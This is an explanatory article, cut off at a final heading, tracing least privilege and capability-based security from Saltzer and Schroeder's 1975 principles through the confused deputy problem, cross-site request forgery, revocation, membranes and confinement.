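# Least privilege and capability-based security, from Saltzer and Schroeder to object capabilities

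## Least privilege and the eight design principles of 1975

Least privilege is the computer security rule that every program and user should hold only the rights needed for the job at hand. Capability-based security is one way to build systems that follow this rule. It lets a program act on a file, a device or another program only if it holds an unforgeable reference that both names the target and permits its use. Both ideas come from the shared computers of the 1960s and early 1970s. Engineers have since built them into processors, operating systems, programming languages and network protocols, but a program that a user starts from an ordinary command line still usually runs with all of that user's rights.

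A program can have far more access than it needs, as copying a file shows. On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, when a user types `cp a b`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) starts `cp` and passes it "a" and "b" as text. `cp` then has to find and open the files with those names itself. Since the user might have typed any names, `cp` must be able to open any file the user can.

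The command `cat < a > b` makes the same copy as `cp a b`, but the shell looks up both names. It opens the first file for reading and the second for writing, then gives `cat` two file descriptors, small numbers that stand for the opened files. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without looking up a name. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses this pair of commands to contrast two styles of access control, and notes that on Unix both programs run with all the user's rights. However, if the system took away everything except the two descriptors, `cat` could still finish the copy, but `cp` could not start it.

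Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, considered the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps write a score into one file. On the desktop systems of the time, it could also delete the user's documents or search their email for something to sell. It could do so without a bug in the operating system, because the system was designed to allow it.

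### The basic terms

A *subject* is a running program, process or object that requests an action. A *resource* is the thing it acts on, such as a file, a device, a service or another object. A *principal* is the person or account responsible for what a program does; when `cp` runs, the principal is the user who typed the command. An *access control list* is kept with a resource and lists the principals that may use it and how each may do so. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. The two descriptors that `cat` receives behave much like capabilities.

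A *permission* is a right that a subject holds directly, while *authority* is everything the subject can bring about, directly or by asking others that hold permissions. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read it. An auditor can find permissions in the system's records at a given moment. To find authority, the auditor must also know how the intervening programs behave, in this case whether Alice will forward the text.

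Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether "least privilege" originally meant least permission or least authority. The harm a program could do depends on its authority, since a program with very few permissions can still do great damage if a more powerful program will act on its requests.

### Shared computers and the proposal of 1966

The rule grew out of time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once from separate terminals. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the example of an airline's booking system. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might want to keep that list from reservation agents so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

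Keeping users completely separate was comparatively easy. Most of the first commercial time-sharing services did so, and added a public library of files open to everyone. Controlling who could use each file and how required far more complex mechanisms, and few complete examples existed. Many of the most widely used commercial batch systems in 1975, including IBM's Disk Operating System for the System/370, had no way to stop a determined user from reading everything on the machine.

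Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT had proposed a general answer in 1966, in a paper that introduced the word "capability". They described a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system that controls the programs running on it. *Early Capability Architectures* (Levy, 1984) explains that in this design every process has a pointer to a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry identifies one resource and its permitted uses. For a segment (a block of memory), the entry might allow reading only, reading and writing, or execution. Another bit marks whether the holder owns the resource and may therefore delete it. To use a resource, the process gives the supervisor a position in the list, and it cannot refer to anything not on the list.

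A process can also create a subordinate with an empty C-list and copy chosen capabilities into that list, optionally with reduced rights. The process cannot pass on a capability it lacks. Dennis and Van Horn intended this for debugging, so that a programmer could run a new and probably faulty procedure without exposing unrelated files to its mistakes. This is least privilege, though not by that name, because the new program has only the capabilities its creator gives it.

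Their design also let one user offer a service to others. The provider hands out an entry capability, which lets a caller start the service only at fixed points. The service then runs with its own C-list plus one capability that the caller supplies, so the caller cannot reach the provider's data, and the service can reach none of the caller's data except what the caller passed to it. Students at MIT used the first working version, on a small PDP-1 computer with five typewriter terminals, until the mid-1970s.

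### Where the principles came from

Jerome Saltzer, by contrast, drew mainly on Multics, a large MIT time-sharing system that relied on access control lists and had controlled sharing among its original goals. The principles changed as he revised a paper about the system. A March 1973 draft, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, listed nine, the August 1973 version seven, and the version published in July 1974 five. Least privilege appears in all three. Saltzer credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in an internal memo, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*. The memo is dated February 1973, but its place in a numbered series suggests 1974.

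Saltzer and Michael Schroeder then wrote the 1975 paper as a tutorial on how hardware and software can protect stored information from unauthorized use or change. They offered principles because nobody had a complete method. Security of this kind is a negative requirement: the designer has to show that no forbidden act is possible, and so must have anticipated every threat. Penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all ended with users writing programs that got at information they had no right to see. Ordinary use does not reveal such holes either, since ordinary users seldom try improper routes. Experience, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, at least supplied some guidance, which they set down as eight principles:

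- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless some rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every resource.
- Open design: rely on secret keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that no single accident or betrayal opens the lock.
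- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the rights that the job requires.
- Least common mechanism: minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on, because it may carry information between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make a designer's mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused access will soon complain, but access that the designer forgot to forbid may go unnoticed because the system keeps working. Multics broke the rule in one place. Its access control lists could contain an entry that excluded one member of a project, followed by an entry that admitted everybody else. Saltzer acknowledged the violation but argued that naming every other member would be clumsy.

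Complete mediation covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Remembering the result of an earlier check saves time but is suspect under this principle, because if somebody changes the rights, the remembered result is wrong until the system updates it. For example, Smith (2012) observed in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that an owner may change the permissions on a file after a program has opened it. Ignoring the change is efficient, but risky where programs run for a long time.

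The principle of psychological acceptability came from watching how people used protection mechanisms. Saltzer reported numerous cases in earlier systems of users ignoring or bypassing the mechanisms for convenience. An early version of Multics also confused its users. Each directory had a common list of access entries that the system treated as an appendix to the list of every file in it. One change to the appendix could affect each file differently, and users often got it wrong. The designers replaced the appendix with a starting list that the system copied into each new file, which was less flexible but let users predict the effect.

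### Why least privilege, and how far

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, whereas later writers tend to present it as a defence against attackers. The rule also keeps interactions among privileged programs to the minimum needed for correct operation, so fewer programs need auditing when someone suspects misuse of a right. If a system can put up "firewalls", internal barriers between its parts, designers can use the rule to decide where to place them. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the rule to the military practice of "need-to-know".

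In his memo, Saltzer used Multics to show how least privilege reduces the work of an audit. Multics arranged its software in rings of trust, with the supervisor in ring zero at the centre. The designers had put the command processor outside ring zero because it did not need the supervisor's rights. Someone certifying the traffic controller, a component inside ring zero, could therefore ignore the command processor, which could not write to the traffic controller's main table. But any program inside ring zero that used pointer variables could reach any data in the ring, so a thorough auditor would have to inspect every such program to be sure that none could alter the table.

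The 1975 wording extended least privilege to all users, whereas the drafts of 1973 and 1974 had covered only programs and "privileged" users. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that one person might have two principals, one with access to a valuable file and another without it for unrelated work, so that a mistake during the unrelated work could not harm the file.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard any of the eight principles as absolute. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings". A violation is a sign of possible trouble and calls for careful review, but the designer may find that the trouble does not matter. Later practice has applied the principles selectively. Smith reviewed twelve information security textbooks and found that almost all of them recognized least privilege, usually under that name. Simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability had lost their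 central place. Companies sell new features, which add complexity, and no single device in a modern network has access to enough of the traffic to check all of it.

Least privilege is widely accepted as a maxim but hard to apply, because someone must know what the job needs. Saltzer found that most violations in Multics came from short-term programming convenience or from cases where no other goal gave the designer any guidance, which suggests that more care would prevent them. Miller and colleagues argued instead that whoever sets a program's rights before it runs usually does not know what it will need, since that depends on what people ask of it and changes as it runs. An administrator who writes a fixed policy must either include every file the user might someday open or break some legitimate use. A system that starts with few rights and asks the user to approve each addition shows so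 many dialog boxes that the program becomes miserable to use.

They argued that no central authority could fix this with more planning, because it would have to understand the duties of every component at every level of the system. That knowledge is local and often appears only when someone makes a request. For example, a user who types `cat < a > b` specifies exactly which two files the copy needs and what should happen to each. The shell can grant the least authority for the job by opening those files and passing them to `cat`, without a separate policy.

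## Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

The shell passes `cat` files that are already open, while a program that relies on access control lists requests each file by name. But many computer scientists have regarded capabilities and access lists as different ways of recording the same facts. If that were right, a designer could get everything capabilities offer by writing more careful lists.

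### One table, stored two ways

The idea that the methods are equivalent rests on a table called the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, used to describe almost all the protection schemes of the time. Its rows stand for subjects and its columns for resources, and each cell lists what one subject may do to one resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), gave a small example with three subjects and three files:

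| | `/etc/passwd` | `/u/markm/foo` | `/etc/motd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

In a real system most cells are empty, so storing the whole grid would waste space. The system can instead store each column with its file, as an access control list. The list for `/etc/motd` gives Bob and Carol read access. Or it can store each row with its subject, as a C-list, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design. Alice's C-list holds one capability to read `/etc/passwd` and another to write `/u/markm/foo`.

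The two methods look equivalent because anyone who has all the rows of the matrix can work out all the columns, and vice versa. The University of Auckland's *Operating Systems Lecture 27* presents them to students as two representations of the same matrix. The computer scientist David Wagner allowed Miller and his co-authors to report that he had thought the two methods roughly equal in expressive power until one of the authors persuaded him otherwise.

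Lampson himself called the two methods "quite different in spirit". He also gave rules for changing the matrix. For example, a subject could copy a right into another subject's row if the right carried a copy flag, and the owner of a resource could add any right to that resource's column. Lampson left open whether an owner should also be able to take rights away. Miller and colleagues argued that later teachers remembered the matrix but forgot the rules. Two systems that start with identical matrices can soon differ, because programs keep creating files, starting other programs and passing on rights.

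### What the table leaves out

Access control lists and capabilities differ in which way their references point, which the table does not show. An access control list is stored with the resource and refers to subjects, so a program must name the resource by some other means, usually a path such as `/etc/motd`. Anyone can type a path, whether or not they may read the file. A capability is held by the subject and refers to the resource, so one reference can both name the file and permit its use.

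Access control list systems and capability systems also differ in how finely they can divide subjects, which the table does not show. Someone has to keep the names in access control lists up to date, which is hard if the subjects are processes that constantly start and exit. In practice these systems list user accounts, which change rarely and can usually be created only by an administrator. All the programs a user runs then share one row. A capability system can give each process, or even each object inside a program, its own list. Least privilege depends on this finer division, because the system must treat a running program as a separate subject before a user can start it with only some of the user's rights.

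Access list and capability systems also differ in who can change rights. Every access list system that Miller and colleagues knew of had an owner right, or something like it, attached to the resource. Whoever could change one entry could generally change the whole list. In a capability system, each subject manages the rights in its own list.

### Seven properties and four models

Miller and colleagues turned these differences, and four others, into seven properties. They then compared access lists with three meanings of "capabilities". In the *rows* model, a capability is just an entry in a subject's row of the matrix. In the *keys* model, it resembles a door key. The holder chooses a key and a lock, and can give a copy of the key to anybody. In the *object-capability* model, it is a reference to an object. The holder uses it by sending the object a message, and can pass it on only inside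 a message.

| Property | Access lists as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Naming a resource always carries the right to use it | no (impossible) | unspecified | no | yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| C. Power to edit rights goes with the subject | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
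| D. A subject must select the right it uses | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Resources can also be subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Passing on a right requires access to the recipient | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. New resources can appear as the system runs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Property D rules out *ambient authority*, which is authority that a program exercises because of who is running it, without choosing which right to use. Miller and colleagues compared it to doors without keys, which open by themselves for anyone entitled to enter. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program that calls `open()` supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

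Property E makes it possible to take back access, and property F makes it possible to confine it. The model of capabilities as keys lacks both properties, so people who used it concluded, wrongly in the authors' view, that capability systems could do neither. Property G distinguishes capability systems from "POSIX capabilities", a Unix mechanism that, despite its name, has only a fixed set of flags. One flag lets a program change the ownership of any file on the system, but the mechanism cannot limit that right to a single file.

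The standard Unix and Windows NT file permissions of 2003 lacked properties A to F. KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, had all seven properties, A to G, as did Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design.

### Hardy's compiler

Properties A and D concern a kind of failure that occurred in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described the failure about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and wrote that it had convinced him capabilities were necessary.

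Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the language people used, and to write them to a file in that directory, STAT. For this they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was in SYSX too. The accident then took four steps:

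1. A user ran the compiler, which accepted the name of a file for optional debugging output, and gave the name (SYSX)BILL.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. Under its license, it could.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

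The compiler was allowed to write to BILL, so the access check gave the correct result, but nothing in the request showed that the name had come from a user. The compiler had authority from two sources. It could use the user's files because the user had started it, and it could write in SYSX because of the license. Its programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but they had no way to specify which authority applied when it asked to open a file. Hardy used the term *confused deputy* for a program that is tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

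Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse names in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not yet exist when the output code was written. A special test for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy wrote that the output code had been correct until the staff added the license. To find the mistake beforehand, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

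Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and the user's. A request to open BILL with the user's authority now failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not concern files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Another possible repair is for the compiler to check the user's rights before it opens a file. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Capabilities and other Protection Mechanisms*, lecture notes that transfer the problem to Unix, explains why this is fragile. The programmer has to add the check almost everywhere the program opens a file, and the check must cover the directories on the path as well as the file. Even then, an attacker may be able to replace the file with a link to a protected one after the check but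 before the program opens it.

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would give it one for the debugging output file. The compiler would use the first to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output, without looking up a name. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability for it and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Whoever chooses the file also supplies the right to use it, as when the shell runs `cat`.

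A separate key for each file would help less. The compiler could safely keep one key for Tymshare's records and accept another from the user, as long as it used each for its proper purpose. But if the programmer had it try every key until one opened the named file, the user could still destroy BILL. Miller and colleagues concluded that removing ambient authority makes this mistake avoidable, and that joining a file's name to the right to use it makes it impossible for users to direct the compiler to a file they may not write.

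### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers are prone to the same failure. When a user logs in to a website, the site usually stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to identify the user. Suppose someone logs in to a bank and then visits a hostile page. A script on the page submits a hidden form to the bank, already filled in with a transfer to the attacker's account. The browser attaches the bank's cookie to the request. The bank finds the cookie valid and moves the money, although the attacker never learned the cookie's contents.

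This attack is called cross-site request forgery. The Internet Engineering Task Force's latest revision of the cookie specification, *Cookies* (2025), attributes it to ambient authority. The web address designates what to do and the cookie authorizes it, so an attacker can choose the address and let the browser supply the authorization. *ACLs Don't* (2009) concluded more generally that access lists cannot give correct answers when more than two principals interact, because the request does not carry the information needed for the decision. In the example, the cookie identifies the user but does not show that a third party composed the request.

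The IETF suggests that sites might instead treat web addresses as capabilities, by putting a secret in the address itself. A hostile page that does not know the secret then cannot make a working request. The IETF cautions that this is "not a panacea", and most of the advice in its specification concerns making cookies safer. For instance, a site can mark a cookie "SameSite" so that the browser withholds it from requests that come from other sites. In the strict form, the browser also withholds the cookie when a user follows a link from webmail to a private project page, so the user gets an error. Embedded widgets and some login systems cannot use this protection because they need the cookie to cross between sites.

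The IETF therefore also recommends tokens, unpredictable values that a site puts in its own forms and checks when the forms are submitted. A token works somewhat like a capability, because only a page that has received it can make the request.

Security specialists did not all describe cross-site request forgery as a confused deputy problem at first. In a debate on a web standards mailing list, Miller (2009) complained that a paper by Adam Barth and colleagues on defences against the attack did not mention confused deputies. Barth later wrote most of the cookie specification, which gives "confused deputy" as another name for the problem.

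### Are the two really different?

The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, as Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. Leichter (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, admired the paper but thought that it cheated a little. In his view, it answered each objection that capabilities could not do something with an improved kind of capability, but never considered that access lists might improve too. He recalled that the operating system VMS had merged a file's own list with others for the process, the group and the whole system. Gutmann (2015), in the same discussion, added that one could "demolish" all sorts of myths with well-chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice.

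Frantz (2015), in a reply also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, denied that the original paper had extended the capability model, because Hydra, the Cambridge CAP computer and KeyKOS were already object-capability systems in the 1970s. On this view, the paper compared the original model with later misunderstandings of it. This is a good answer to the charge about capabilities, but it does not rule out improving access lists to match them.

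Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), came closer to settling that question. They pointed out that only property A is impossible for access lists. Existing access list systems lacked other properties too, but in theory someone could build one that has them. In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell had proved access lists equivalent to capabilities understood as rows of the matrix, but their model did not include property A.

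To test property A, Rajani and colleagues defined a small programming language in which every memory location *r* has an owner, O(*r*), and every piece of code runs at an authority level, ρ. The code may write to *r* only if ρ ≥ O(*r*). They gave the language two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks this condition when the code tries to write. Under the capability rules, it checks earlier, whenever the code obtains a reference that would permit writing.

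Both sets of rules block every unauthorized write, but Rajani and colleagues proved that access control permits everything the capability rules permit, and more. For example, suppose some code may write to location *r*₁ but not to *r*₂, and it stores a reference to *r*₂ in *r*₁. Access control lets the program finish because it never writes to *r*₂, while the capability rules stop it because the code is not allowed to hold that reference.

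Access lists and capabilities are not equivalent when naming a resource also gives the right to use it. However, the proof relies on a particular model of capabilities, in which the system checks every value against a written policy. Object-capability systems usually skip this check and treat holding a reference as sufficient permission.

Some policies also suit access lists better. Leichter's example was a rule that only people working in "Area 51" may use a certain file. The system has no list of those people, so it must apply some test. An access check can apply the test when someone tries to use the file. A capability system would need an extra program to hold the capability for the file and examine each request, in effect building an access list out of capabilities. Frantz had noted that this is possible, though he wondered why anyone would want to do it.

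### What a capability does not prevent

A deputy can still misuse a capability that it rightly holds. Rajani and colleagues made this precise with what they believed to be the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks. A program is free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either nothing the attacker does affects the final value there or the attacker could have written that value directly. By this standard, the capability rules protect a simplified version of Hardy's compiler, but the access control rules do not.

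But the capability rules fail when the attacker influences what the deputy writes rather than where it writes. In one example, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker can change into one the attacker cannot, so the attacker supplies data but no reference. Rajani and colleagues compared this to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them on to the database. The server legitimately needs its access to the database. In another example, a program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls.

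This limits a claim often made for capabilities. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, said that between five and eight entries in a well-known list of the ten main web security risks were arguably confused deputy problems, and it classed many injection attacks as such problems. Even if that is right, capabilities alone would not prevent the injection attacks.

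Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks if trusted code never holds a reference to a protected location that the attacker wants to change. They acknowledged that this restriction would make their language useless for almost all practical purposes. For example, a compiler that charges for its services must be able to write to the billing file, and its users legitimately influence that file because a longer program may cost more to compile. Their definition of a confused deputy attack therefore exempts code that programmers mark as deliberately acting on a user's data.

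Another defence tracks where each value came from. The system labels every value by the least trusted source that has influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. Rajani and colleagues also tracked influence through branches and loops, which stopped every confused deputy attack in their language. It also stopped some harmless programs, and such tracking slows programs down.

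## Passing on, narrowing, revoking and confining authority

With capabilities, the user of Hardy's compiler gives it access to one output file. The user may later want to revoke that access, and may want to prevent the compiler from passing it to other programs. Saltzer and Schroeder saw both as weak points of capability systems, along with finding out who has access to a given resource.

### Three problems and a layered remedy

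In their example, a user, Doe, gives Smith a capability to read a segment, and Smith stores a copy somewhere. Doe then realizes that the segment contains confidential information. Doe cannot disable Smith's copy, because nobody knows where it is. The only remedy is to destroy the segment, which also cuts off everyone Doe still trusts. Smith may meanwhile have given copies to other people without telling Doe. To list everyone who can reach the segment, Doe would have to search the whole system for copies of the capability and then trace every path by which someone could reach one.

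Designers had tried to limit the copying of capabilities. A "copy bit" could stop the holder of a capability from storing it. A counter could limit how many steps a capability travelled from its source, and CTSS, an early MIT time-sharing system, allowed two steps. But a procedure also passes capabilities to give another procedure exactly the objects it should work on, so every limit on copying makes capabilities less useful. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that, given what was understood in 1975, it was best to let capabilities circulate freely only in the lowest layer of the system and to use access control lists in the layers above.

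In their design, each segment has an *access controller*, a protected record that contains the segment's address and its access control list. Programs refer to the controller by an identifier, which they may copy freely because it gives no access by itself. A write then proceeds as follows:

1. The program asks to write at some position in the segment.
2. The processor uses the identifier to find the access controller, and presents the user's principal along with the request.
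3. The memory system searches the list for that principal.
4. If it finds the principal, it checks whether the entry permits writing.
5. If so, it takes the segment's address from the controller and performs the write.

Repeating this search at every memory reference would be slow, so after the first check the processor copies the address and the permitted kinds of access into a "shadow" register. This copy is a capability, but programs cannot see it or pass it on.

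Doe can now revoke Smith's access by deleting a name from a list, although shadow registers already in use keep working briefly until the system clears them. Multics had a similar arrangement, with software checking access lists and hardware checking descriptor tables. The drawback is that the name of a resource no longer carries the right to use it. The controller checks who is running the program, so a deputy like Hardy's compiler can be confused again. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote thirteen years before Hardy described that problem.

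### Lending access and taking it back

A different remedy keeps free copying but makes the shared capability lead to its target indirectly. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, worked towards this remedy by examining the alternatives. If program A gives B a capability and later sends a weaker one to replace it, B may keep both. If A controls B, it can search B's memory and weaken every copy, but it must stop B during the search, and some copies may already have gone elsewhere. An object's owner can change its internal identifier, but this makes every existing capability for the object useless, including those whose holders did nothing wrong. The copy bit would prevent a program from even passing a non-copyable capability as an argument, which Redell thought made it "virtually useless".

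With indirection, A gives B a capability for an intermediate object that leads to the target, and later disables the intermediate object. In an object-capability system, an ordinary program can do this without special help from the kernel:

```
function make_forwarder(target):
    forwarder = object:
        on any message m:
            if target is none: fail
            return target.send(m)
    revoker = object:
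        on revoke():
            target = none
    return forwarder, revoker
```

In the usual illustration, objects have human names. Suppose Carol manages a folder of documents, and Alice has references to both Bob and Carol.

1. Alice calls `make_forwarder(Carol)` and receives a forwarder, F, and a revoker, R.
2. Alice sends F to Bob and keeps R. When Bob sends a message to F, F passes it to Carol and returns the answer.
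3. Bob sends F to Ted. Bob needs a reference to Ted to do this, and has no direct reference to Carol to give away.
4. Alice sends `revoke` to R, which makes F drop its reference to Carol. Bob and Ted still hold F, but their messages now fail.

Miller and colleagues used this arrangement to answer the common claim that capability systems cannot revoke access. They agreed that nobody can take a capability away from its holder. Alice instead makes the capability useless, and she does not need to know that Ted ever had it.

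Alice cannot use R to cut off Bob without also cutting off Ted, since both depend on F. She could do so only if Ted had been given a separate forwarder from the start. Bob can cut off Ted alone if he puts a second forwarder in front of F and gives Ted access only through that. Redell wanted grantors in the middle of a chain to have this power. In his example, a program receives capabilities for the same object from two other programs, and each of those two should be able to revoke only the capability it gave.

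A forwarder helps only if Alice creates it before sharing, because it has no effect on a direct reference to Carol that Bob already has. Forwarders also take time. Redell pointed out that for a segment of memory, calling an intermediate program would probably take much longer than the memory access itself, and that Bob would have to call a program where he had expected to read a segment. Saltzer and Schroeder described his proposal as placing the indirection in the memory-mapping hardware, where it could be fast and the holder would not need to know about it. KeyKOS and EROS, a later capability-based operating system, stored the destination of a chain of forwarders so that most uses could go there directly. Hydra also had its own mechanisms for revocation and confinement, which Cohen and Jefferson described in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*.

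Revoking delegated authority is still difficult in hardware. *Capstone* (2023) proposes an extension to processor instruction sets, motivated partly by the complaint that delegation generally cannot be undone with capabilities in the style of CHERI, an earlier processor design.

### Wrappers, membranes and seals

Alice may want Bob to have less access than Alice has, rather than access for a limited time. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one before passing it on is called *attenuation*. A read-only wrapper is a simple case:

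```
function read_only(file):
    return object:
        on read():
            return file.read()
```

A read-only wrapper around a file has no `write` method, so a request to write fails. The kernel or language does not need a special "read-only" right, because the wrapper is an ordinary object. Programmers can build other wrappers the same way, such as one that only allows appending to a file or one that works only ten times.

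This works for a plain text file but not for Carol's folder, because a message such as `get("budget")` returns a reference to a file, and the wrapper would pass that reference to Bob with full rights. A forwarder has the same problem. If Bob obtains a file through F, he keeps the direct reference after Alice revokes F. Miller and Shapiro noted that their simple forwarder relies on Carol never giving its clients a direct reference to itself.

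A *membrane* closes the hole by wrapping every reference that passes through it, in either direction:

```
function make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object:
            on any message m with arguments a1, a2, ...:
                if not enabled: fail
                result = x.m(wrap(a1), wrap(a2), ...)
                return wrap(result)
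    revoker = object:
        on revoke():
            enabled = false
    return wrap(target), revoker
```

If Alice gives Bob a membrane around Carol, a folder, the file that Bob gets from Carol comes wrapped, and so does anything he gets from that file. The wrappers share one switch, so a single `revoke` disables them all. The membrane must wrap arguments too. Otherwise Bob could send Carol an object of his own, and Carol could pass that object a direct reference when calling it. A practical membrane must also unwrap an object that crosses back to its own side and wrap any references inside error reports. Revocation cannot recover text that Bob has already copied.

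Sometimes a program has to carry a capability that it should not use. A *sealer* and *unsealer* pair handles this:

```
function make_seal_pair():
    contents = empty private table
    function seal(value):
        box = new object with no methods
        contents[box] = value
        return box
    function unseal(box):
        if box is not in contents: fail
        return contents[box]
    return seal, unseal
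```

Alice can seal a capability for Carol and give the box to Bob to deliver. Bob can store the box or pass it on, but only a program that holds the matching `unseal`, such as Ted, can get the capability out. If Ted's `unseal` succeeds, that also proves that the box was made by someone who held `seal`. A program that manages bank accounts could seal each account's record and give the boxes to its customers, who could use them to refer to their accounts without being able to open the boxes. Redell's full design used a general form of sealing both for revocation and for new types of object like these accounts.

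### Confinement

Forwarders and membranes control what Bob can do to Carol, but they do not stop him from telling others what he learns. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a company that buys a fast sorting program from an outside supplier. The program is useless without the company's data, but the company cannot know whether the program makes illicit copies unless someone audits it completely. Checking every borrowed program, or writing them all in-house, would cost most organizations too much. *Confinement*, a term Lampson introduced, means letting such a program work on data while ensuring that it cannot pass information or rights to anyone outside a chosen set.

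In an object-capability system, confinement depends on which objects hold references to which others. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has references to both, so a message can link two objects only if some path already joined them. If no references run between a group of objects and the outside, in either direction, the objects in the group cannot pass a capability out, however they behave. The model of capabilities as keys lacks this safeguard.

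The customer still has to know that the borrowed program starts without hidden connections. Miller and Shapiro compared the problem to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The calculator may give wrong answers, but if no wires come out of the box, it cannot report the customer's figures to its maker. In their software version, the manufacturer, Max, puts the program's code into a *factory*, a small object that contains code but no capabilities. The customer, Cassie, trusts the short program that makes factories and can check that Max's factory came from it. She then uses the factory to start a fresh calculator and supplies every reference it starts with. KeyKOS confined programs with such factories. The method would not work with a calculator that was already running, because Cassie could not tell what references it had.

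### Boebert's argument

Many researchers nonetheless believed that capability systems could not confine programs. Miller and colleagues traced much of this belief to a three-page paper that W. E. Boebert presented in 1984. The paper concerned two rules for handling classified information, which let a program read only material at or below its own clearance and write only to places at or above it. The rule about writing, known as the star property, prevents a program from copying a secret it has read to a less secret place.

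Boebert imagined a machine with two levels. Alice and a memory segment called Low are at the lower level, and Bob and a segment called High are at the upper level. The system hands out capabilities as the rules allow. Alice may read and write Low and may write to High, while Bob may read and write High and may read Low. The attack is short:

1. Alice writes the capability for writing to Low into Low itself.
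2. Bob reads Low, as the rules permit, and picks up that capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the new capability to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues accepted that the attack works on the machine Boebert described, but replied that it assumes a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. Almost all capability systems, including KeyKOS and EROS, use separate operations for reading and writing capabilities and for reading and writing data. If the system lets only data cross between levels, the attack fails at step 2, because Bob can read the ordinary contents of Low but cannot extract a capability from it.

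Boebert's assumption was plausible, because programs could mix capabilities and data freely in any segment of the "typical" capability system that Redell put together from the designs of the early 1970s. But a fix had been available since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed reading data from a segment and using a capability found there as rights that a system might grant separately.

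Miller and Shapiro showed that a programmer can get the same result without a special rule in the kernel. In their example, Cassie creates two objects, a reader and a writer, that share one variable. She gives the writer to the lower program and the reader to the upper one. The writer accepts only integers. Data can then travel up but not down, and capabilities cannot cross in either direction. Miller and Shapiro also quoted Boebert, who later called the 1984 paper "no more than an offhand remark".

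The attack still works where a capability is just a string of bits, as in the distributed operating system Amoeba, because anyone who can send data can send a capability. Some later systems of this kind added defences. Signed tokens sent over a network have the same problem.

None of these methods closes a *covert channel*, a way of signalling through something not meant for communication. A confined program can vary how often it fetches memory pages, and a program outside can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. The confined program can also stop, so that its user reveals this to the program's author by asking for help. Saltzer and Schroeder credited D. Edwards with the phrase "banging on the walls" for this kind of signalling. The graph of references cannot show such signals because they travel through the processor, memory and time that programs share. Miller and Shapiro explicitly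 excluded them from their claims about confinement.

Redell observed that covert channels cannot carry capabilities. A program may leak the bits that make up a capability, but the system will not accept those bits as a capability. A system can therefore confine rights completely even if it leaks information. Confining rights does not by itself protect a secret, because someone who has received the contents of a file no longer needs the right to read it.

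### Can a right leak?

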